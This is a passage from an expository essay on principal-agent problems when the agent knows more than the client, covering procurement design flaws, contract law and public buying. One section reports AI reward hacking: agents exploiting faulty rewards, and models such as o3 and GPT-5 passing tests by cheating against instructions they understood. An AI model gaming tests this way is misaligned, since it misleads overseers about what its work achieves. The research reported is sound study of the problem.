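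Auster and Pavoni prove a general version of this result and apply it to financial advisers, who have a reason to tell clients about very safe and very risky investments but not about those in between. They found in survey answers from Italian retail investors that advisers offered less knowledgeable clients fewer products, which those clients saw as more extreme. In their model, the adviser can distort the choice more when the client knows less at the start. So the loss depends on how much more the agent knows about the options than the principal does, and a more capable agent could widen that gap by finding options that nobody else has thought of.

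An agent may also have a reason to narrow the gap in awareness. Francetich and Schipper (2020), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who is unaware of events that affect her supplier's costs. Some suppliers gain by telling her about these events before she offers a contract. Because other suppliers don't gain from this, she also learns something about a supplier when he tells her.

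### Making capability a variable

None of these models covers what happens as the agent's reasoning improves. A computer simulation in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2021) comes closer. In each of 20 periods, a principal offers an agent a share of the output, which is the sum of the agent's effort and a random factor such as market conditions. Neither knows the average of the random factor, so each estimates it from memory. Reinwald and colleagues treat a longer memory as higher intelligence. They gave each party a memory of one, three, five or unlimited periods, combined these with three levels of randomness, and ran each of the 48 combinations 700 times.

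The principal did almost as well as in the standard theory, however long either party's memory was. The agent did 20 to 60 percent worse than in the theory, mainly because the principal, who sets the agent's share, offered too little. Giving the agent a longer memory made no significant difference to either of them.

The agent in the simulation decides only how hard to work. More effort always raises output, so a longer memory can't help him discover a way to earn more by harming the principal. The simulation shows that a principal can cope with an agent who predicts the market better than she does, but it doesn't show that she can cope with one who can find a gap in her contract.

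Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate an agent's capability from its alignment. They study several principals whose agents interact, such as passengers whose self-driving cars share a road. Alignment measures how similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's. Capability measures how close the agent gets to the best result available by its own preferences, whatever those are. With one principal and one agent, their main theorem reduces to

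loss ≤ 4*Km*(1 − *A*) + *r*(1 − *C*)(*u*₁ − *u*₀)

The loss is how far the principal's result falls short of the best she could have had. *A* is alignment and *C* is capability, both between 0 and 1. *m* measures the strength of the principal's preferences, *r* is *m* divided by the strength of the agent's preferences, measured the same way, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the agent's best and worst possible payoffs. *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of preferences.

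As capability rises, the second term shrinks to zero, so the upper limit on the loss falls, but the loss itself can still rise. For example, three climate systems met the museum owner's first contract, worth 9, 6 and 2 to her, and the engineer wants only to minimise his costs. If he is fully capable, he builds the cheapest, which is the one worth 2, but if he is so incompetent that he picks one at random, she can expect (9 + 6 + 2) / 3 = 5.67.

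Sourbut and colleagues also generated small random games, with about ten outcomes each, and varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. The researchers report that the overall pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes. It makes sense that more capable agents help when alignment is 0.9, because those agents mostly want what their principals want. But the alignment measure covers every outcome, including many that no agent would choose. Two sets of preferences can be very similar overall and still differ badly about one rare outcome, and a more capable agent is more likely to find that outcome if it prefers it.

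### Experiments with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether the loss grows with capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained AI agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control, and the video game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agent's neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the accuracy of its observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one.

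In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars trying to join a motorway. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward was average speed. Agents with larger networks learned to stop cars on the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could keep moving fast. In some tasks, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, and testing only weaker agents would have given little warning of this.

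Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), studied reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. They used a 6-billion-parameter model in place of the human judge and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements. They then trained language models to score highly on the imitations. As this training continued, the imitations' scores for the language models' answers kept rising, while the judge's scores rose and then fell.

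The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. When the system wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the judge's score followed *d*(α − β*d*), which peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With reinforcement learning, it followed *d*(α − β log *d*). The constants α and β depended on the reward model, and larger reward models gave better results.

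Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at about the same distance, and the gap between the imitation's score and the judge's was about the same. Optimising past the peak therefore lowered the true score, but using a larger model did not make this harm worse. Pan and colleagues count both longer training and larger networks as greater capability, but Gao's results suggest that the two can have different effects. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) later found a similar decline in models trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

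### Cheating by recent models

The agents in Pan's experiments could learn what their designers wanted only from the reward. Current language models know a great deal about what people usually want, and they still exploit faulty tests. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating those instructions. On one version, built from real software issues, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. More capable models generally cheated more often, although stricter instructions could greatly reduce the rate.

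How often an agent cheats also depends on its opportunity to do so. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of attempts on one set of research tasks, but in under 1 percent on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR didn't consider the figures robust. This makes it hard to tell how cheating changes with capability, because the measure of capability depends on how cheating is scored.

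More capable models don't always cheat more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports that these models wrote code tailored to particular tests about two-thirds less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic ran this evaluation itself, but the result suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour while making their models more capable.

A more capable model might also work out what the principal forgot to say. Yang, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that language models met requirements missing from their instructions about 41 percent of the time. But when they changed the model or the wording, performance was about twice as likely to get worse if the instructions had left requirements out. A principal therefore can't assume that a newer model will guess everything its predecessor did.

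A model can understand the principal's intention and still not act on it. METR asked o3 ten times whether the kind of cheating it had done was consistent with what the user wanted, and o3 answered no all ten times.

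## Mistakes in the specification that the agent notices first

An agent may also see that the instructions are wrong. A competent engineer reading the museum owner's contract for the first time would probably have noticed her mistake about where to put the machinery, and he could have corrected it with one sentence. Whether he would have done so depends partly on what he could earn by waiting until she had signed.

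### Why bidders keep quiet

Herweg and Schmidt (2020), in *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study a buyer who knows her design may have flaws but not what they are. She publishes the design, and each of two sellers privately notices some of its flaws or none. She then holds an auction. The lower bidder wins the contract and is paid the price his rival bid, which normally makes it best for each seller to bid his true cost. Sellers can report flaws before the auction. The winner can also report one afterwards, but then he and the buyer must renegotiate the contract. If nobody reports a flaw, it becomes apparent when the work is nearly finished, and the buyer bears the loss.

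Suppose the museum owner wants a new storeroom, and her drawings show a doorway too narrow for her largest paintings. The flaw would cost her 20. A wider doorway costs an extra 4 if she corrects the drawings before the auction. It costs an extra 10 once building has begun, because she has ordered other things to fit the old drawings and the two sides may argue over who should pay. Fixing the flaw is worth 20 − 4 = 16 before the auction and 20 − 10 = 10 once building has begun.

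A builder who reports the flaw early gets nothing for it. The owner corrects the drawings, both builders add 4 to their bids, and he is no more likely to win the contract than before. If he waits until he has won it, she can't get the wider doorway without his agreement. With equal bargaining power, they split the surplus of 10 equally, so she pays him 15 for work that costs him 10, and he gains 5.

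He can't simply sell her the information before the auction, either. Anyone can claim to have found a flaw, so she won't pay until he tells her what it is, and once he has told her, she has no need to pay. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962.

Refusing ever to renegotiate would remove the reward for silence, but builders would have little reason to believe the owner's refusal, because both sides would gain from changing the contract once the flaw came out. Keeping to the refusal could also be expensive, since even honest builders discover some flaws only after work has begun. Herweg and Schmidt give the example of Berlin's new airport, where the plans made several escalators two feet too short. The builder pointed this out after winning the contract and asked for a stiff price increase. The airport company accused the builder of withholding the information on purpose and refused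 to pay. The builder followed the plans, and the airport needed an extra staircase of three steps to reach the floor.

### Three kinds of waste

In the auction, a builder who has seen the flaw bids 5 below his cost because he expects to gain 5 by renegotiating later. In the table, one builder can build to the original drawings for 100 and the other for 103 or 108. The owner's total cost includes the price, any later payment for the doorway, and the loss of 20 if nobody fixes it.

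| Who sees the flaw | Builders' costs | What happens if they hide it | Owner's total cost if they hide it | Owner's total cost if they report it early | Waste from hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper builder only | 100 and 103 | He wins and fixes it late | 118 | 107 | 6 |
| Both builders | 100 and 103 | The cheaper one wins and fixes it late | 113 | 107 | 6 |
| Dearer builder only | 100 and 103 | He wins and fixes it late | 115 | 107 | 9 |
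| Dearer builder only | 100 and 108 | The cheaper one wins and nobody fixes it | 123 | 112 | 16 |

Herweg and Schmidt call the extra cost of a late change inefficient renegotiation. It wastes 6 whenever the winner has seen the flaw. Inefficient production occurs when the higher-cost builder uses his knowledge of the flaw to win. If his cost is 103, he bids 98 and beats his rival's bid of 100, so the job costs 3 more than it should, on top of the 6. If his cost is 108, he bids 103 and loses, and he has no reason to tell anyone about the flaw. The lower-cost builder, who hasn't noticed it, then builds the narrow doorway. This is inefficient design, and it wastes the full 16 that an early correction would have been worth.

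Competition limits what the builders gain but doesn't get the flaw reported. When both have seen it, each bids 5 less, which passes the winner's gain back to the owner. She still pays 6 more than she would have after an early report. Neither builder profits from silence in that case, but each would profit if he alone had seen the flaw, and neither can be sure that his rival has seen it.

### Paying for early reports

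Herweg and Schmidt propose that the buyer pay for reports of flaws separately from awarding the contract. The owner publishes her drawings and invites the builders to send sealed reports of flaws to an independent arbitrator who knows the trade. The arbitrator checks each report and estimates the harm the flaw would do and the cost of fixing it early and late. A builder who is the only one to report a flaw receives 5, the amount he could have gained here by hiding it, winning the contract and renegotiating. If both builders report it, neither is paid. The owner then corrects the drawings and auctions the improved design.

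If only the cheaper builder has seen the flaw and his rival's cost is 103, he makes 8 whether he hides the flaw or reports it. He earns 3 from the auction in both cases, and the other 5 comes from renegotiation if he hides the flaw or from the arbitrator if he reports it. The more expensive builder would make 2 by hiding the flaw if his cost were 103, and nothing if it were 108, so he prefers the reward of 5 for reporting it. A builder who expects his rival to report the flaw gains nothing by hiding it, because the owner will correct the drawings anyway. With the rewards included, the owner's total cost in the four cases is 112, 107, 112 and 117, which is less in every case than when the builders keep quiet.

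The owner can make this offer without listing the possible flaws, because she only promises to follow a rule, and the arbitrator supplies the numbers after a builder names a flaw. She does need to estimate her own bargaining power, because the reward depends on it. The arbitrator's estimates can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average and the builders don't mind risk.

The mechanism works only if any expert in the industry can confirm a flaw and estimate its consequences once a seller has pointed it out. This is plausible in construction, where arbitrators already decide whether a finished building has defects and what repairs should cost. But if only the agent could understand a flaw, the arbitrator could not tell it from an invented one, and would either reward nonsense or refuse to pay for good advice.

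Herweg and Schmidt also start with sellers who notice flaws for free. If builders have to search, a reward of 5 may be too small. Suppose there is an even chance that the drawings contain the flaw, and a builder can be certain of finding it with a review that costs him 3. If his rival isn't looking, the review earns him 2.5 on average, so he doesn't do it, although it would be worth an average of 8 to everyone together. Herweg and Schmidt show that paying the full early surplus, here 16, gives builders the right incentive to search. But the reward and the wider doorway would then cost the owner 20, as much as the flaw itself, so she would benefit only when both builders found the flaw and neither collected the reward.

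Sellers might also agree to divide the flaws between them, so that each collects a reward for being the only one to report. Herweg and Schmidt think this would be harder than ordinary collusion between bidders. To make the agreement, a seller would have to tell his rival about a flaw, and the rival could then threaten to report it himself.

A better-informed buyer could pay less. *Bayesian Implementation and Rent Extraction in a Multi-Dimensional Procurement Problem* (Herweg and Schmidt, 2018) describes a buyer who penalises a seller for failing to report a flaw that his rival reports. The seller loses the profit he would have made from having low costs. If one seller is likely enough to notice a flaw that the other notices, the buyer need not pay extra for reports. But to set the payments correctly, she must know how likely the flaw is, how likely each seller is to notice it, and how their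 costs vary, and the owner who forgot about humidity would know none of this.

### What changes cost in practice

Herweg and Schmidt report that design flaws in Boston's Big Dig, which moved a highway underground, led to renegotiation in more than 3,200 cases and added $1.1 billion to construction costs. The engineering firm Bechtel had estimated that one tunnel contract would cost about $260 million. The lowest bid was $218 million, but the contract later grew by $128 million.

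Herweg and Schmidt's model predicts a low bid followed by a large increase when the bidder has seen a flaw, but the same pattern can occur when nobody has. They note that unforeseen geology, new regulations, changing demands from the client and corruption all contributed to the project's overruns. They call the evidence of deliberate concealment mostly anecdotal, because contractors have legal reasons not to admit to it. But representatives of several construction companies told Schmidt privately that they were interested only in the flaws in a public project, since competition left no profit in the well-specified parts.

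The evidence on the cost of making changes is better. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that adapting to changes accounts for 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid on highway paving contracts in California. This covers disruption, haggling and disputes, but not the labour and materials for the changed work itself. Herweg and Schmidt quote the study's estimate that renegotiation costs between 55 cents and about two dollars for every dollar of change. In a survey of US state officials and contractors, reported in Construction Briefing's *Why contractor consolidation and public cutbacks drive up US road build costs*, more than three quarters of respondents named changes of scope as the main reason for overruns.

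In California, contractors bid a unit price for each work item. The state multiplies these prices by its engineers' quantity estimates and chooses the lowest total. A bidder can therefore profit from a mistaken estimate without renegotiating. In an example from Bajari and colleagues, the engineers expect to need 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. A contractor expects the job to need 5,000 tons more asphalt and 3,000 square yards less sidewalk. If he raises his asphalt price from $25.00 to $26.60 and cuts his sidewalk price from $9 to $5, his total bid stays the same, but he expects to earn $20,000 more. The state can reject very lopsided bids, and Bajari and colleagues found that such bidding added much less to prices than adaptation costs did.

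Competition should lead contractors to lower their bids by a dollar for every dollar they expect to profit from changes. But in a 2007 draft of the study, bids rose with the payments for certain changes, which suggests that those changes cost contractors more than the state paid. This counts against the idea that contractors usually profit from design mistakes. However, the data include changes that nobody could have foreseen, and they don't show how often a bidder spotted a flaw and kept quiet. Either way, the state pays for its mistakes, because contractors who expect costly changes bid more.

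### Contracts that are easier to change

A fixed price gives the builder good reason to control his costs, but any change to the design means renegotiating the price. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the builder's costs and a fee, so they can agree on changes more easily, but the builder has less reason to economise. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, model a buyer who chooses between these contracts when a comprehensive design is expensive. They find that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects.

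For example, suppose a fixed price would lead the museum's builder to save 10, but each change would cause losses of 6 from delay and argument that a cost-plus contract would avoid. The fixed price is better if the owner expects one change, and the cost-plus contract is better if she expects two. To choose, she needs to know roughly how many mistakes she has made, but not what they are.

The buyer could also discuss the design with one builder instead of holding an auction. Herweg and Schmidt, in *Auctions vs Negotiations*, find that negotiation is better when sellers are likely to know of improvements, renegotiation is costly and the buyer's bargaining position is strong enough. Negotiation also gives the seller more reason to look for improvements. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, examined private building contracts in Northern California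 from 1995 to 2000. Their results suggest that auctions may discourage communication and stop buyers from using the contractor's expertise in the design.

### How much to think before signing

The owner can also look for flaws herself, or pay a consultant to do it. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, asks how much of this is worth doing. In his model, a buyer and a seller start with a standard design that may be wrong. Before they sign, the buyer can spend resources on thinking about alternatives. The more she spends, the more likely she is to find the right design if the standard one is wrong.

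Finding the right design early avoids the cost of changing it later. The buyer also avoids sharing the gain from that change with the seller, but this only moves money between them. She may therefore spend more on thinking than is best for the two together, and Tirole calls the resulting contract too complete.

To fit the storeroom to his model, suppose that the right doorway costs no more than the wrong one if the drawings show it from the start. Leaving the wrong one in place would cost the owner 16, and correcting it later would cost 6, so a late correction is again worth 10, of which the builder gets 5. The drawings have an even chance of being wrong, and if they are, the owner has an even chance of finding the flaw. Raising her chance of finding it by one percentage point saves the two of them 0.03 on average, but it is worth about 0.04 to her. She gains more than the joint saving because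 finding the flaw lets her avoid paying the builder his 5, while she gives up only the discount of about 2.7 that he would have offered on drawings that might be wrong.

The same discount can persuade a builder who bargains with her alone to speak up, if he has little enough to gain from a late change. In this example he gains more by hiding the flaw, because 5 is more than 2.7. But if a late correction cost 12 instead of 6, it would be worth only 4, and his half would be 2. Assuming she looked equally hard for flaws, he would then do better to point out the mistake and charge the full price for the corrected drawings.

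Tirole finds that competition between sellers generally doesn't reduce how much thinking the buyer does before signing, because the winning seller can still exploit a flaw afterwards. Trust does reduce it, because a buyer who can rely on the seller to follow the spirit of the contract can sign the standard design and deal with mistakes when they appear. Otherwise, Tirole observes, she does best to be good at spotting mistakes but seem like a novice, because a seller who expects to gain more from her mistakes gives her a larger discount.

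### Who bears the risk in US law

If a contractor follows a design that turns out to be wrong, a court may have to decide who pays. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1918 decision in *United States v. Spearin*. George Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, and the government's plans required him to relocate a sewer that crossed the site. He built the new section exactly as specified. About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst the new section and flooded the site. A dam that the plans didn't show had diverted water into it from a connecting sewer.

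The Court held that a contractor who must build to the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. The contract required Spearin to inspect the site and check the plans, but the Court ruled that these general clauses did not shift the risk to him.

The Spearin doctrine protects a contractor who follows a design specification, which sets out what to build and how, including dimensions and materials. It generally doesn't cover performance specifications, which state the required result and leave the contractor to choose the method. The museum owner's demand for machinery inside the storeroom was a design specification, so she would normally bear any loss it caused. If she had instead set limits for temperature and humidity, the engineer could have put the machinery in the corridor and would have been responsible for the result. But she would have needed to know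 that humidity mattered to write that specification.

American courts expect contractors to ask about obvious errors before they bid, because otherwise the doctrine would let a contractor knowingly build to a faulty plan and charge for the correction. In *Beacon Construction v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims held that a bidder who sees an obvious omission or conflict in the documents must raise it rather than save it for a later claim.

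This duty doesn't cover hidden flaws, because courts judge what is obvious by what a reasonable contractor would notice. A contractor who knew of a hidden flaw may still lose his claim, but he can say he discovered it only after work began, and Herweg and Schmidt assume that the buyer can't prove otherwise. The duty therefore gives a buyer little protection when her contractor notices more than most.

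## How much the buyer's competence matters in public procurement

If the law gives a buyer little protection from a seller who notices more than she does, her own competence ought to matter a good deal. This is hard to test, because purchasing records rarely show how well the buyer understood what she was buying. Economists have instead used employees' opinions of their own office, or compared the prices that different officials pay for the same goods.

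### Competent buyers take on harder work

*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) covers 122,533 contracts that US federal bureaus awarded and completed between 2010 and 2015. A bureau is part of a larger agency, such as the Bureau of Prisons in the Department of Justice. The contracts, all competitively awarded and worth more than $25,000 each, were for services and works such as medical care, IT support and building repairs.

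The average price rose from $531,700 at signing to $891,600 at completion, and the average duration from 244 days to 486. These averages hide a lot of variation, since about half the contracts had no overrun of either kind. To compare contracts of different sizes, Decarolis and colleagues scored each one for cost and for time:

performance = planned amount / (planned amount + overrun)

A contract that was supposed to cost $100,000 but cost $125,000 scores 0.8, and one with no overrun scores 1. The two sides renegotiated the price or the completion date 2.47 times on average.

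The researchers measured competence using a yearly survey of federal employees, which includes the question "How would you rate the overall quality of work done by your work unit?" They averaged the answers, given on a five-point scale, for each of 96 bureaus. Most bureaus employ many people who have nothing to do with contracts, so the rating isn't simply an opinion about how the contracts went. But a bureau full of excellent scientists could get a high rating even if its purchasing office was poor.

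At first sight, competence seems to do harm. These are the two agencies with the highest ratings and the two with the lowest:

| Agency | Competence rating (maximum 1) | Cost performance | Time performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| NASA | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Department of Justice | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

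Decarolis and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of what the agencies buy. When they compared bureaus within the same agency on contracts for the same type of work, of similar value and length, competence had a small positive effect. A bureau whose rating was one standard deviation higher did 0.05 standard deviations better on cost and 0.03 better on time. They suspect that these estimates are too low, because the records leave out much of what makes a project difficult.

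### Deaths in the buying office

The researchers needed something that changed a bureau's competence but not the difficulty of its projects, so they used deaths among its staff. They reasoned that suddenly losing an important employee disrupts an office, especially one that depends too much on a few people.

The study uses two variables, known as instruments, to estimate the effect of competence. The first is whether a white-collar employee of the bureau who was under 50 and earned at least $50,000 died that year. The second is whether any of the bureau's white-collar employees died that year in the state where the contractor was to do the work. The method divides the change in contract performance after a death by the change in the competence rating. For example, after a death of the first kind, cost performance was 0.05 standard deviations lower and the rating was 0.20 lower, so the estimated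 effect of competence is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

Using both instruments together, Decarolis and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in competence improved cost performance by 0.37 standard deviations and time performance by 0.36. These effects are seven and twelve times as large, respectively, as those in the simpler comparison. The same rise in competence corresponds to 29 percent less cost overrun, 23 percent less delay, and about half as many renegotiations, or 1.3 fewer per contract.

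They also estimated that if every bureau were as competent as NASA's John Glenn Research Center, which is more competent than nine tenths of the others, the average contract would cost about $120,000 less and finish 39.5 days sooner. The total saving over the whole sample would be $14.7 billion, or a third of all cost overruns.

### What the deaths can establish

Deaths in the buying office are unlikely to be related to how hard a contract is, so if contracts go worse after a death, the difficulty of the project is probably not the reason. The researchers also looked for signs that bad workplaces caused the deaths. They found no suicides among federal managers in those years, and controlling for the few bureau features that did predict deaths made no difference to the results.

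The method also assumes that a death affects contracts only by lowering the office's competence. But a death may also leave the office short of staff for months, or without the only person who knew what had been agreed with a supplier. Decarolis and colleagues reply that the survey question is broad enough to cover anything that makes an office work less well. That preserves the assumption, but "competence" then means nearly everything about how the office runs, so the method can't isolate the effect of knowing what to ask for.

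Another difficulty is that large bureaus are more likely than small ones to have an employee die in any given year. The first instrument records a death for 91 percent of contracts, so it partly separates large bureaus from small ones. Controlling for the number of white-collar staff hardly changed the estimates, which makes it less likely that bureau size explains the results.

Other checks suggest that the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. About a sixth of the contracts ended at more than four times the planned cost or duration. Excluding them reduced the effect on cost from 0.37 to 0.14 and the effect on time from 0.36 to 0.16, so competence seems to matter most for avoiding extreme overruns. When the researchers compared each bureau only with itself in other years, the effect on cost was only 0.03, and the effect on time was 0.22 and weakly significant. They attribute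 this to how little a bureau's rating changes over six years. A different method, based on changes over three years, again gave effects of about 0.4.

The timing of the deaths comes closest to testing whether specification matters. When only deaths in the six months before the bureau signed the contract were used, the estimated effects were 0.57 on cost and 0.28 on time. Decarolis and colleagues conclude that the buyer matters most before signing, when it works out what it needs, describes this to bidders and drafts the contract. The effect was also stronger for bureaus that awarded more complex contracts, and for award procedures that gave officials more discretion. However, deaths in the six months after signing were too weakly related to the competence rating to serve as an instrument, so the size of the effect of competence during the work is unknown.

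### Knowledge or teamwork

The same survey asks employees whether the people they work with cooperate, whether their unit can recruit people with the right skills, and whether it deals with poor performers. Across bureaus, answers about cooperation account for 83 percent of the variation in the competence rating, compared with 55 percent for poor performers and 40 percent for skills. After accounting for cooperation, the other two explain almost none of the remaining variation. Cooperative bureaus also had smaller overruns, but the researchers had no instrumental variable here and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

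A bureau's experience, measured by how often it had bought the same type of work before, was almost unrelated to its rating and made no clear difference to how its contracts went.

Knowledge still matters. Buying a complicated service takes engineers, lawyers and people who understand the market, and Decarolis and colleagues think cooperation matters because no single person has all this knowledge. The museum owner in the earlier examples has no colleague to ask about humidity. In a large museum, a conservator might know about it, but the contract could still leave it out if nobody in the purchasing office spoke to her. Both museums would produce the same faulty specification, but only the large one could correct it using knowledge it already had. Decarolis and colleagues therefore suggest certifying whole purchasing offices as well as individual officials.

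### Different prices for the same goods

In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) assessed competence by what officials achieved rather than by employees' opinions of their own office, which are an indirect measure. They used 16 million public purchases in Russia from 2011 to 2016 and concentrated on goods that any supplier can sell off the shelf.

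A purchase involves an organisation that needs the goods, such as a school or a hospital, and a procurement officer who manages the auction. The officer publishes a description of the goods, a maximum price and the deposit that bidders must pay. Suppliers then bid anonymously online, and the lowest approved bid wins. If only one supplier qualifies, as happened in 22 percent of cases, it gets the contract at the maximum price without an auction.

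Best and colleagues sorted the purchases into narrow groups by analysing the text of the contracts, so that they could compare the prices of nearly identical goods. They then divided each price into parts:

log price = effect of the item and circumstances + officer effect + organisation effect + remainder

The circumstances of each purchase include the quantity, the month and the region. The effects of officers and organisations can be separated because many organisations work with several officers, and many officers with several organisations. If a hospital pays less when a new officer takes over, and that officer also gets low prices for a school, the officer is probably the reason. The data contain 65,000 such changes of officer. When an organisation moved from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best, its prices fell by an average of 18 percent at the time of the change. Moves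 in the other direction raised prices by about as much.

Officers and organisations together accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices, roughly half each. Best and colleagues estimate that bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12 percent, or $10 billion a year. The better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. Measures of corruption did not help predict which buyers were better.

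Such differences exist in Italy as well as Russia. Decarolis and colleagues cite an estimate by Bandiera, Prat and Valletti that public buyers there would save 21 percent if they all paid as little as the best tenth.

The Russian study provides little evidence about specifying work that the buyer doesn't understand, because it concerns familiar goods such as printer paper. The researchers compared similar goods to remove most differences in quality, so that they could measure price. Specifications do play a small part in their theory, in which a less competent buyer may ask for unusual features that make the goods more expensive to supply. That flaw in the specification raises the price but doesn't affect the quality of the goods.

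Buyers accounted for 24 percent of the variation in delays, renegotiations and cost overruns, and those who paid less tended to do better on these measures too. So the low prices don't seem to have come from suppliers who later failed to deliver or asked for more money.

### A rule that helped the worst buyers

Governments can't easily make their officials more competent, but they can change the rules the officials follow. Best and colleagues studied a rule that favoured Russian manufacturers. Under this rule, which covered certain goods for part of each year, a supplier that won with foreign goods received only 85 percent of its bid.

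Best and colleagues explain why a rule that handicaps some of the best suppliers might lower prices rather than raise them. In their model, an efficient foreign supplier and a less efficient local one each decide whether to bid for a contract. If a poor buyer makes bidding expensive, with large deposits or demands for bribes, the local supplier often stays away because it expects to lose. The rule improves its chances, and the extra competition can lower the price. Under a good buyer, who makes bidding cheap and easy, both suppliers would have bid anyway, so the rule only gives the foreign supplier less reason to bid low.

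The results fit this account. The rule saved 12 percent when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, and 0.7 percent when the most effective quarter did. Some of the very best buyers paid more under the rule. A government that tested it only in its best offices might have rejected it, even though it would have saved money in the least effective ones.

### On time, on budget and not much use

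None of these figures measures the quality of the work directly. If the museum owner who forgot about humidity accepted the climate system worth 2 on time and at the agreed price, her contract would score a perfect 1 for both cost and time. Suppose another owner agreed to pay 100, learned about humidity halfway through and paid an extra 10 to control it. She would have a better storeroom but a lower cost score, 100 / 110 = 0.91.

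The direction of the error is unclear, because competent buyers may need fewer changes, having asked for the right thing at the start, or may make more because they notice problems sooner. Decarolis and colleagues removed some of the problem by leaving out amendments that added new work outside the original contract, but many useful corrections would still count as overruns. The researchers acknowledge that other economists have defended renegotiation as a remedy for contracts that are too rigid. They treat it as a cost mainly because haggling is expensive, as the California paving contracts also suggest.

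They excluded research contracts because cost and duration are poor measures of whether research has succeeded. This was sensible, but it removed the contracts in which the supplier is most likely to know things the buyer cannot specify or judge.

Auditors also use delays and cost overruns to assess some of the most difficult public projects. In *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 18 projects that NASA was building and testing. Over the previous year, two had reported delays totalling two months, and three had reported cost overruns totalling $501.4 million. Most of the projects did well on these measures, but the results depend on what the plan promised. A generous budget is easier to keep to, and a spacecraft built within budget may not be the one scientists most needed.

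### Canada's Phoenix pay system

A detailed inquiry into one project can show whether the product worked and what the client knew. In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It also planned to centralise pay services for nearly half of those bodies, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The government wanted to process a payroll of about $22 billion a year more cheaply and efficiently.

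The new system, Phoenix, went live in February 2016 and failed badly. Canadian HR Reporter's *An ‘incomprehensible failure’* quotes the auditors' finding that the system could not perform some critical functions, such as processing requests for retroactive pay. Phoenix cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and left tens of thousands of employees with financial problems.

The department responsible for the Phoenix pay system knew enough to ask for the right system, since anyone in charge of a payroll knows that employees are sometimes owed back pay. The auditors found that it also knew about many of the critical weaknesses before the launch. Global News reported that the department never tested the system properly, and that the executives responsible either ignored warnings or didn't understand them. They put the schedule and budget ahead of what the system could do, according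 to a statement by Auditor General Michael Ferguson in ITBusiness.ca's *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’*.

There is also some evidence that the specification was poor. The department consulted other departments and agencies poorly during development, and they would have known about needs of their own that the central team had missed. But the team could have got this knowledge by asking, since it was already inside the government. A proper trial would also have shown that retroactive pay didn't work, whether or not anyone in the department understood the software.

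Phoenix is poor evidence that clients get bad work because they can't specify or judge it. Its executives had enough information to delay the launch but went ahead. Ferguson wrote in his message to Parliament that the audit could establish how the project had failed, but not why nobody had realised it would fail or stopped to reassess it. He could explain this only as a breakdown of both management and oversight.

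Even a clear case of a bad specification would be hard to generalise from, because inquiries mostly look at projects that failed. Suppose that 80 of 100 public IT projects have clients who don't understand the technology, and that 10 projects fail, 8 of them with such clients. Anyone who read only the 10 inquiries would find an ignorant client in 8 of them and might well blame the clients. But the failure rate is 10% whether the clients understood the technology (2 of 20) or not (8 of 80), so in this example the clients' ignorance made no difference. To find that out, somebody would have to examine the 90 projects that didn't fail, including the 72 whose clients knew just as little.

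## Letting the agent depart from its instructions

A client who doesn't understand the technology can leave the details out of the specification and let the agent decide them. She then benefits from the agent's knowledge, but where their preferences differ, she gets what the agent prefers. Economists compare these two effects, and in a simple model they can calculate when delegation is worthwhile.

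### Advice or authority

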